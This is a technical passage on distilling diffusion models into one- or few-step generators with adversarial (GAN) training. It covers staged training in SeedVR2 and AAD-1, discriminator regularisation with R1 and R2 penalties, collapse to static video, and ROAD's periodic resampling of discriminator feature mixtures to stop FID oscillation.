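Distillation starts the generator from a trained diffusion model instead of random weights. The local theorems need a generator that is already close to the data, and a trained diffusion model is much closer. It isn't always close enough, since a model built for many steps can perform badly when it is run in one. *SeedVR2* (2025), a system for restoring damaged video, therefore repeatedly halves the number of steps, from 64 to one, before adversarial training begins.

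Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *AAD-1*, do something similar for a model that generates video piece by piece, using one step per piece. They first train it to imitate a diffusion model's outputs, then to match that model's distribution, and only then introduce the discriminator. They found that starting with adversarial training was unstable. Applying the distribution-matching and GAN losses together was also unstable, because the first pulled the generator towards the diffusion model and the second towards real video.

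The discriminator in *AAD-1* also uses remedies that work on the Dirac-GAN. It receives samples with added noise, and approximate versions of R1 and R2 penalise it when a small disturbance changes its score. *SeedVR2* uses both penalties, and *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2025) combines them with a relativistic loss, the same family as R3GAN's pairing loss. The approximations avoid differentiating through the discriminator's gradient, which is awkward in very large networks.

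Another common technique limits how much of the discriminator can change. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a frozen copy of a diffusion model extracts features and only small networks on top of it learn. Its own method reduces an eight-step image model to two steps and uses the eight-step model's images as the "real" data. These may be easier for the fast model to match than photographs, which would bring the game closer to being realisable.

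Collapse still occurs in newer forms. Li, Zeng and colleagues report that earlier one-step video generators could get stuck on their first frame and produce an almost static clip. The discriminators in those systems scored each frame using only the preceding ones, so they did not penalize the gradual loss of movement. A discriminator that processes the whole clip and gives it a single score largely avoided this, because it gives a static clip a low score even when each frame would be acceptable given the ones before it.

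Long training runs can still oscillate. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) distilled two large image models, SDXL and SD3.5, using only a GAN loss. Their discriminator reads features from a frozen image network through a random mixture of channels. Earlier methods chose this mixture once and kept it. With a fixed mixture, the images improved quickly, but then the FID began to oscillate and slowly got worse.

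This oscillation differs from the chase on the circle because the discriminator had almost stopped changing. It still separated real from generated images by a wide margin, about 5.0 on its own scale, while the generator got worse. When Li, You and Huang replaced the mixture with a new random one, the margin fell to about 0. They concluded that the two networks had adapted to one particular view of the images, in which some of the generator's faults were hard to see.

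They draw a new mixture at regular intervals, every 5,000 steps in the runs they analysed, and continue training, which prevented the late decline. They also limit how sharply the discriminator can respond to its input, because a transformer-based discriminator collapsed without such limits. The R1 penalty applies to each of the discriminator's output scores instead of to their average. The resulting one-step version of SDXL reached an FID of 11.03, better than that of the multi-step model it came from.
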